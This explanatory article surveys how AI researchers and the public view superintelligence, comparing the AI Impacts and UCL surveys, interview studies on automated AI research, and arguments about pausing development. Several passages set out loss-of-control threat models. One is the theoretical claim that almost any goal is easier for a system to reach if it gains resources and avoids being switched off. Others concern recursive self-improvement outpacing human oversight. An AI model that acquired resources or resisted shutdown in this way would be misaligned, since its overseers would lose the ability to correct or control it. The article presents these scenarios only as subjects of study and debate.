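# Expert and public attitudes to superintelligent AI, and their effects on policy and research

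## What superintelligence is and how mixed attitudes are measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists as of December 2026, but leading AI companies are trying to build one, and many of the people involved expect both great benefits and grave dangers from it. Researchers were already divided over the danger in the early 1970s, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Pollsters now ask the general public similar questions, and legislators argue over what to do. Poll results are hard to compare because pollsters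 define superintelligence differently and often combine several questions into one.

### Superintelligence and related terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition describes a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the step before it, is AI about as capable as humans across the full range of intellectual tasks. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) draws the same distinction.

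Definitions differ on how far beyond human ability a superintelligence must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. A signatory of an October 2025 statement against superintelligence, writing in Asia Times, uses individuals as the comparison and describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a still lower standard, a machine smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It is therefore consistent to expect Amodei's machine within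 a few years and DeepMind's not for decades.

Much of the argument about speed concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, although its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People still chose most of the goals. If AI chose the goals too, each generation might arrive sooner than the last and leave people less time to notice mistakes. Genewein and colleagues also list factors that could slow the process. Training runs and experiments need time, energy and money however clever their designer is, and systems that learn from their own output often stop improving.

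Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. It matters more as systems become more capable, and greater capability is also why superintelligence attracts such opposite feelings. A machine that outperforms whole research fields could find cures that human researchers would miss, and its owners could run as many copies as their computers allowed, which would make skilled work cheap and societies rich. But people could hardly check the machine's work, or outmanoeuvre it if it pursued the wrong goal. Many theorists expect trouble even from harmless-sounding goals, because almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and isn't switched off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in defining loss of control as AI systems operating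 outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The result could be extinction, or a permanently worse future with people at its margins. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the potential upsides enormous and the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic.

### Likelihood, value and policy

"Attitudes to superintelligence" can cover three questions: how likely superintelligence or some result of it is, how good or bad that would be, and what governments, companies or researchers should do. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

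A hypothetical respondent, Ana, thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build superintelligence by 2045. If that happens, she sees a 70% chance of cheap cures and wide prosperity and a 30% chance of humans losing control, and on balance she expects it to be good. She still wants a law against building it until developers can show that they can control it, because she thinks cures would still be valuable if they came ten years late, while a loss of control would be permanent. A pollster who asks only about likelihood will count Ana as a believer, one who asks about the outcome will count her as an optimist, and one who asks about the law will count her as an opponent. If she decided that a rival country would ignore the ban, she might oppose it without changing her forecast or her hopes.

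*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report, describes a survey that asked 2,000 Americans when such machines would arrive, whether their long-run effect would be good or harmful, and whether they should be developed. It defines them as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. The median respondent gave them a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Although 34% expected harm and somewhat more than a quarter expected good, supporters of development slightly outnumbered opponents, by 31% to 27%. Expected outcome and support were strongly correlated, at 0.69, but expectations still account for only about half of the variation in support (0.69 squared), which leaves plenty of room for people whose support doesn't match the outcome they expect.

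Research on everyday AI has a similar problem. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, cite a criticism that studies of "acceptance" fail to separate a person's willingness to use AI, willingness to let it make decisions, and judgement of whether society should want it. Heavy use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that someone welcomes superintelligence.

### Ambivalence and how to measure it

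Ana's hopes and fears are both strong, so psychologists would call her ambivalent. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, defines ambivalence as one person holding both positive and negative evaluations of the same object. An indifferent person holds neither. Uncertainty is about what will happen or what the facts are, and a person can be ambivalent without it. A radiologist who was sure that superintelligence would cure cancer and abolish radiology could feel strongly both ways about it. Polarisation describes a population. If half a country longs for superintelligence and half dreads it, the country is polarised, even if nobody in it feels torn.

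A single scale from "against" to "for" cannot separate these states. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet, whose attitude to suicide might come out as "neutral" on such a scale, with all his conflict and indecision lost. The usual remedy is to ask two questions. How positive is your view of the thing, if you ignore its bad side? How negative is it, if you ignore the good side? Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) combined the two answers in an index that psychologists still use:

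A = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive evaluation and N is the strength of the negative one. The average of P and N measures how intense the feelings are. The formula subtracts the gap between them, which measures how one-sided the feelings are. With P and N each rated from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very), a few typical respondents score as follows.

| Respondent | P | N | For-or-against balance (P − N) | Ambivalence (A) |
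|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Enthusiast | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 |
| Enthusiast with misgivings | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

If respondents can report only the balance of their feelings, the ambivalent and the indifferent respondent both score zero, the exact middle. The index puts them three points apart. But if W is the weaker of the two evaluations and S the stronger, the formula simplifies to (3W − S)/2, so the weaker feeling counts three times as much as the stronger one. A few misgivings therefore raise the enthusiast's score from −0.5 to 1, the same as the indifferent respondent's. For this reason, a careful study publishes P and N as well as A.

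Riketta compared the index with direct reports of mixed feelings from 100 German students. The students read short lists of adjectives about an imaginary fellow student, ranging from all flattering to all damning, and gave separate positive and negative ratings as well as the direct reports. The Thompson, Zanna and Griffin index correlated at 0.62 with the direct reports, the highest of six rival formulas. Earlier studies had found weaker correlations, with a median of 0.42 across formulas. So opposed evaluations and felt conflict overlap but are not the same, perhaps because people can hold both evaluations without having them in mind at the same moment.

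The closest evidence to this subject is about robots. In *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) had 45 people, nearly all of them students, rate robots and staplers. On a nine-point scale from negative to positive, the two scored almost the same, with 5.89 for robots and 5.80 for staplers. But robots scored 4.31 on the ambivalence index and staplers 2.34, and when participants were asked directly about conflicting thoughts and mixed feelings, they gave robots 5.70 out of 9 and staplers 2.99. The sample was very small and nobody rated superintelligence, but the result suggests that a middling average on a single scale can hide mixed feelings. Stapels and Eyssel also cite a questionnaire study of 1,146 people in Japan and Europe in which positive and negative attitudes to robots correlated at only 0.21, whereas the correlation would be close to −1 if the two were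 simply opposites.

Large surveys of AI often ask just one question. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Such a question does not distinguish someone with mixed feelings from someone who has never thought about the issue.

The difference matters in practice because ambivalent people tend to put off decisions and look to their peers for guidance. But a meta-analysis that Stapels and Eyssel cite found that ambivalence weakens the link between attitude and behaviour only among people who think they know the subject well. Among those who feel less informed, which on superintelligence probably means most of the public, mixed attitudes predict behaviour as well as one-sided ones.

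### Judging a poll

The first thing to check about a poll is how the pollster recruited respondents. For a probability-based panel, the pollster recruits people by random draw, often from a list of postal addresses, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, many of whom answer online surveys for small rewards. Pollsters weight opt-in samples to match the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. This works if the volunteers resemble other people with the same traits, but they may well differ on questions about technology.

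The margin of error measures how far a survey result is likely to be off because of random sampling. For a share p among n respondents, it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 3 percentage points when 1,000 people split evenly. The margin is larger for subgroups. The 2019 chapter reports separate forecasts for 195 respondents with computing or engineering degrees, and a percentage from a group of that size can be off by 7 points. A lead also has a wider margin than either share alone. For the 31% to 27% split over development, the margin would be a little over 3 points in a simple random sample of 2,000, so the 4-point lead is only slightly larger than the margin. For opt-in samples, these figures also assume that the volunteers behave like a random sample.

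Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, and a margin of error doesn't account for it. Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Response rates in three of the groups were 65% among people at a conference on AGI, 29% among the 100 most-cited AI authors and 10% among members of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference-goers put a 24% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the most-cited authors 8% and the Greek researchers 6%. The most worried group also had the highest response rate, which pulled the overall average up to 18%. Weighting the four groups equally would have given 14%.

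A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or options of a question. To reduce this risk, Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" and avoided "singularity" and even "artificial intelligence", which they feared would lead respondents to link the questionnaire to a particular camp. The answer format can matter as much as the wording. Müller and Bostrom asked each expert to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which let experts record both hope and fear, while the Americans in the 2019 chapter had to pick a single outcome. Policy questions are also worth checking for assumptions. For example, "Should companies pause until the technology is safe?" assumes that a pause would bring safety and leaves out what rivals would do meanwhile.

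Salience is the weight an issue carries when people vote or act. A voter may tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal but not consider the issue when voting. Open questions about the country's most important problem measure salience better than a list of policies to approve, because respondents have to raise the subject themselves.

### Tracing an attitude to a decision

If a state passes an AI safety law and most of its residents say they fear superintelligence, the fear may have produced the law, or the two may only coincide. Three checks help distinguish these possibilities.

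The first check on whether an attitude influenced a decision is timing, which is the easiest to apply. The attitude must come before the decision, and the case is stronger if opinion moved and the decision followed soon after. A poll taken after a vote is weak evidence, because politicians' speeches also shape opinion. The second check is the reasons the deciders gave in debates, memos or resignation letters. These deserve more trust if the speaker gave them in private or suffered for giving them, since anyone can pick a public reason that sounds good. The last check, and usually the hardest, is to look for other explanations and ask whether the decision would probably have happened without the attitude. Legislators may want donations, a company may want to slow a competitor, and a widely reported accident may move people who had no view on superintelligence.

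The checks give conflicting results for Anthropic's warning about recursive self-improvement. The company said it was concerned about loss of control. But the Miami Herald pointed out that on June 1, 2026, three days before the warning, Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, and that its rival OpenAI was preparing to do the same. The warning also advertises Anthropic's product by saying it may soon build its own successor. The timing fits sincere alarm and salesmanship equally well. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic had issued the same warning before it had shares to sell, and whether it accepted any disadvantage by slowing its own work.

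News reports described Anthropic's policy request in two ways. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. The Miami Herald quoted Anthropic as wanting the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and a person can want that option without wanting anyone to use it yet.

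## Surveys of AI researchers and why they disagree

The two largest surveys of AI researchers appear to contradict each other, mostly because their questions differed. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of human extinction or something about as bad at 10% or more. In the 2024 survey, researchers named the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only about 3% named a catastrophe of that kind. Some of the gap may also come from who chose to reply, but that is harder to establish.

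### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts invited around 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 (15%) took part. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the organisers invited everyone they could contact who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. They paid respondents $50, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, in which Grace defends the method. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. To keep it short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of the questions, so some results are based on 2,700 answers and others on a few hundred.

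Most of the long-run questions concerned high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would not have to be superintelligent, because they could be only slightly better than workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. So the survey is mainly evidence about attitudes to a stage that many respondents expected to come well before superintelligence.

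### Hope and fear in the same answer

For the main question on consequences, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction, with milder good and bad outcomes and a roughly neutral one in between. The median respondent gave 10% to the best outcome and 5% to the worst. The mean for the worst was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave it a large share.

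Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

More than half of the researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In total, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Net optimists made up 68% of the sample, and 48% of them, or about a third of all respondents, were in this group.

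These answers measure uncertainty more than ambivalence, which means having strong feelings both for and against the same thing. A researcher who gives a 60% chance to flourishing and 10% to extinction is uncertain which will happen, but may feel only eagerness.

### How the extinction questions were worded

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares these questions with the "extremely bad" option of the five-outcome question.

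| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

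The question about extinction from losing control of AI drew higher answers than the one about extinction from AI advances in general, which looks illogical because the first is only one way the second could happen. But the difference in the last column is 4 percentage points, and with groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 5. The medians exaggerate the difference because people favor round numbers. Many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half.

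More seriously, all three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. A respondent who expects humans to survive, but dependent on machines and with no say in the future, should give as high a probability as one who expects everyone to die. AI Impacts acknowledges that the data don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents' written comments point to other disasters. It is therefore fair to describe the result as the probability of an "extinction-level outcome", but not of "extinction".

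### Faster or slower, and more safety research

Researchers who share a forecast can still disagree about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster progress, in a sample where most people saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

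Respondents were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful rivals would take the lead. Without that assumption, support for slower progress might well have been lower. Respondents also did not have to say how a slowdown would come about, so the 35% do not necessarily support a law to impose one.

Respondents agreed far more about safety research, which Grace and colleagues defined as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Seventy percent thought society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Safety research is easier to support than a change of speed, since researchers who want faster progress give up little by supporting it.

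Respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will give you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. A majority (55%) also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, though many researchers seem to have serious fears of their own.

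### Earlier surveys and outdated forecasts

In 2012 and 2013, the experts whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 18% on average, twice the 2023 figure. A very worried group from a conference on AGI raised the earlier average, so the difference doesn't show that researchers have become less worried.

AI Impacts' own earlier waves are easier to compare. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every wave. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. This is surprising, since ChatGPT and two open letters about AI's dangers appeared between those two waves. The fall probably wasn't caused by AI Impacts extending its invitations from two conferences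 to six venues, because respondents from the original two answered much like everyone else in 2023. Dropout rates may explain it, since 27% of those who began the 2022 survey didn't finish, compared with 5% in 2023. If unworried people were more likely to drop out, the 2022 figure was too high.

The 2023 wave's timelines are already out of date. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years sooner than the forecast made a year earlier. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI systems had done both mathematical tasks by late 2026. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for human-level AI on the forecasting site Metaculus also moved earlier, from 2039 to 2031, between 2023 and 2025.

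The dates were already unreliable in 2023, because they varied with the wording of the question. The 50% date was 2047 when AI Impacts asked about the automation of all tasks and 2116 when it asked about all occupations, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34. This problem affects the question about good and bad outcomes less, because respondents assumed that the machines would arrive. But someone who imagined having decades to prepare might answer it differently now. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

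### The University College London survey of 2024

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) set out to learn what researchers think without asking them for predictions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that probability questions treat respondents as if they had privileged access to the future and hide the variety of their concerns. They collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI categories of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This population is broader than AI Impacts' and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team invited 99,516 people, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Just over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

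O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The higher figure matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower figure matches the 4,260 whose answers the team used. About 5% of those invited completed it, compared with 14% who reached the last question of AI Impacts' own survey.

Among the UCL respondents, 54% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater. These questions were about AI in general, and a researcher could have answered with medical scans and translation in mind, so the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to superintelligence.

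Of the researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey neither defined the term nor gave a date. Asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, four in ten said no and 29% said yes. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the rest to want fast development, but also more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%). Believing that AGI is coming seems to make both reactions more likely, so it is a poor guide to which one a researcher will have.

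### What the open question measured

The best-known UCL result comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered. The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they read the answers themselves. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three. For example, they put an answer about "rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk and one about fake news under misinformation.

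Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people. The team explained in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it wanted to learn how the people closest to the technology see its risks, and that it did not value the answers as predictions.

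The coders used so many categories that every share is small, and the size of each depends on how they defined the categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI, meaning superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. An AI Impacts respondent with any of these worries might have had them in mind when giving a probability for extinction or disempowerment. Added to existential risk, they come to 10.4%, which would be level with malicious use. That figure is an upper limit, because one answer could count in several categories and some of the people who mentioned advanced AI may have meant something milder. Even at that limit, about nine in ten researchers named something else first.

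O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The answers don't support so strong a conclusion, because half of the same respondents called AGI inevitable, and a question about someone's greatest worry doesn't measure their other worries.

### How both results can be accurate

A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will one day cause human extinction can truthfully give AI Impacts that figure and still name misinformation as her main worry to the UCL team, perhaps because a relative was just taken in by a faked video. Judging how likely a risk is differs from ranking worries. People worry about what is already happening, what they feel able to prevent, and what affects their own work, and an unlikely disaster of uncertain date can rank low on all three.

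Other results in the AI Impacts survey support this explanation. In it, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), control of populations by authoritarian rulers (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals was seventh, and AI with the wrong goals reducing the role of humans in decisions was tenth. When asked about concern, AI Impacts' respondents therefore put misinformation well above runaway AI, much as UCL's did. The two groups of respondents may disagree far less than the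 surveys' headlines suggest.

But more than 30% of the AI Impacts respondents thought that even the lowest-rated scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. An open question that allows one answer measures which worry comes to mind first, so it cannot pick up these others. A prompted question can, but it may also record opinions that people formed on the spot. The UCL figures are more useful for predicting which risks researchers will raise at a public meeting, while the AI Impacts figures show that the field as a whole does not consider an AI catastrophe far-fetched.

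Neither team measured ambivalence directly. Bao, Calice and Brossard came closer in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They sorted people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI, and 40.9% of the scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive. The questions were again about AI in general, but the results suggest that mixed views are the most common among scientists and that knowing the subject doesn't remove them.

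### Objections to the wording

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, and that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. His objection has some merit, because someone who has never considered a possibility may feel that 0% is a rash answer once a questionnaire raises it, and write 5% to be safe.

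In reply, AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction, and that four differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that no single phrase is responsible for the results. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four questions mention extinction, so they can't show what respondents would have thought if the survey hadn't raised it.

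A related doubt is whether people who write "5%" mean one in twenty. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and AI Impacts argues that anyone with a minute probability in mind would round it to 0% or 1%. It adds that many respondents gave more than 10%, which is hard to explain as clumsy rounding. The survey also found that people who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. I would expect the reverse if people gave these numbers because the question surprised them.

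### Objections about who replied

Non-response bias may also have skewed the results. About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited did not take part, and if worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones, the published figures overstate how worried researchers are.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers and 150 reply. Of those, 57 (38%) put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and 93 put it lower. If the two groups are equally likely to reply, about 380 of the 1,000 hold the more worried view. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, the 57 come from a group of about 235 (a 24% response rate) and the 93 from a group of about 765 (12%), so the true share is about 23%.

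If s is the share of worried people among those who replied, and worried people are k times as likely to reply as others, the true share is s / (s + k(1 − s)). For s = 38%, this gives the following results.

| How likely worried researchers are to reply, relative to others (k) | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 5.5 | 10% |

The median of 5% is sensitive to who replied. Of the respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about half, and any larger imbalance would put the true median below 5%. It would take an extreme imbalance to bring the true share down to one in ten.

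AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt an imbalance of that size. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part on that basis. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, just 10.3% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest. Those who had given it little or very little thought had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to take part and gave higher probabilities of disaster when they did, which would have lowered the survey's overall estimates. Women were also less likely to take part, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind.

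The result for people who had thought little about the subject is the strongest part of this reply, because few of them can have joined to spread a warning. It supports the median more strongly than it supports the share who gave at least 10%, which depends more on people with strong views. But selection could have inflated that share only to a limited extent. If all of the 10.3% with a particular interest had given at least 10%, the share among everyone else would still be about 31%. Selection can also work in the other direction, as when Dietterich, a sceptic, saw the questions and left. When AI Impacts later asked people why they had declined its 2024 wave, two of the twelve who answered mentioned the consequences they expected from such research, among other motives, but twelve answers are too few to settle anything.

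UCL's survey has the same problem, with a lower response rate and no payment to attract less interested people. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Nobody knows which way this skewed their results.

### Interviews about automated AI research

Surveys with fixed options can't show much of the reasoning behind an answer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report 25 interviews from August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews were about AI that does AI research, the first step towards recursive self-improvement. Twenty of the 25 researchers placed it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

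The 80% figure applies only to the people interviewed, who were not a representative sample of the profession. The interviewers found the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops on related topics, and recommendations from earlier participants. Of those interviewed, eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. People who agree to talk for an hour about automated AI research probably consider it important. The interviews do show why informed people fear it and where they disagree.

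Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse by speeding everything up. In 17 interviews, they feared that AI would change faster than people could understand or control it. Six mentioned concentration of power, since the first company or country to automate its research could get far ahead of everyone else. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use, so outsiders would not see what was happening.

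Experts' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* imply that a deadly global catastrophe from AI is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists among the forecasters agreed that this is because rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of killing 10% of the world's population, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

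Field and colleagues found the clearest division between company researchers and academics. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. They regularly discussed the consequences at work, and their managers encouraged it. The academics saw more obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognising an original idea before anyone has tested it. One PhD student said that raising the subject in a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

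Each group had an explanation for why the other was wrong. Company researchers pointed to their first-hand experience of progress and to a series of failed predictions that it would stop. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress and that true believers leave universities to join them. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows who is right. Since the interviews, AI has advanced very quickly at coding and mathematics, which favours the company researchers' view that progress would continue but doesn't settle how dangerous it is. Even in 2025, only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, although doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

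This division also helps to explain the UCL results. Most of the UCL respondents were academics, and they answered a year before these interviews, before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had appeared. AI Impacts drew more of its sample from the leading machine-learning conferences, where company researchers also publish. But it found median extinction probabilities of at least 5% among academics as well as people in industry, so the difference in employers can explain only part of the gap between the surveys.

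The interviewees shared this alarm but disagreed about policy. They split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Supporters liked having a rule simple enough to trust, which one former company researcher called "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Critics argued that a precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, might have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", would be hard to measure or enforce. Some also feared that an early limit would block useful work and a late one would come after the harm.

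Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Like more safety research in the 2023 survey, transparency appeals to people with opposite expectations. Sceptics can support reporting because they expect it to show that little is happening, while worried researchers can support it because they expect it to give some warning.

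Field and his co-authors took some shortcuts in analysing the interviews. One person devised the categories, nobody checked them independently, and the AI system Claude sorted participants' positions on several of the main questions. Small differences in the counts therefore mean little, though a majority of 20 out of 25 would still be a majority if a few positions had been sorted wrongly.

### Researchers' views in November 2026

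A year after those interviews, Conitzer (2026) observed in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies were beginning to pursue recursive self-improvement, and that many of the people involved were asking whether humanity should start it at all, and on what conditions. He argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If he is right, a precise probability of disaster is less trustworthy than the range of answers around it.

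Support for a slowdown also appears to be growing. On November 7, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

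This majority isn't directly comparable with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, because the two figures measure different things. AI Impacts asked which speed of overall AI progress would make people most hopeful. The 2026 result concerns frontier development, and it combines researchers who want it to go more slowly, including those who would welcome a modest delay for testing, with researchers who want it to end. It is plausible that researchers changed their minds after three years of such rapid progress, but showing this would require asking comparable samples the same question in both years.

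## Commentators on whether superintelligence is desirable

Researchers who put the same probability on a catastrophe often want different policies, and surveys rarely record why. Commentators explain their reasons in books and essays. Five positions cover most of the debate: nobody should build superintelligence with present methods; it should come as fast as possible; it should come, but later; AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly; and talk of superintelligence mainly serves the companies selling AI. Supporters of these positions disagree about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone could control it, and about values, such as how much the deaths of people who are old or ill today should count against a risk to everyone.

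### The case for a ban on present methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for a ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), quotes the book's central claim that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction.

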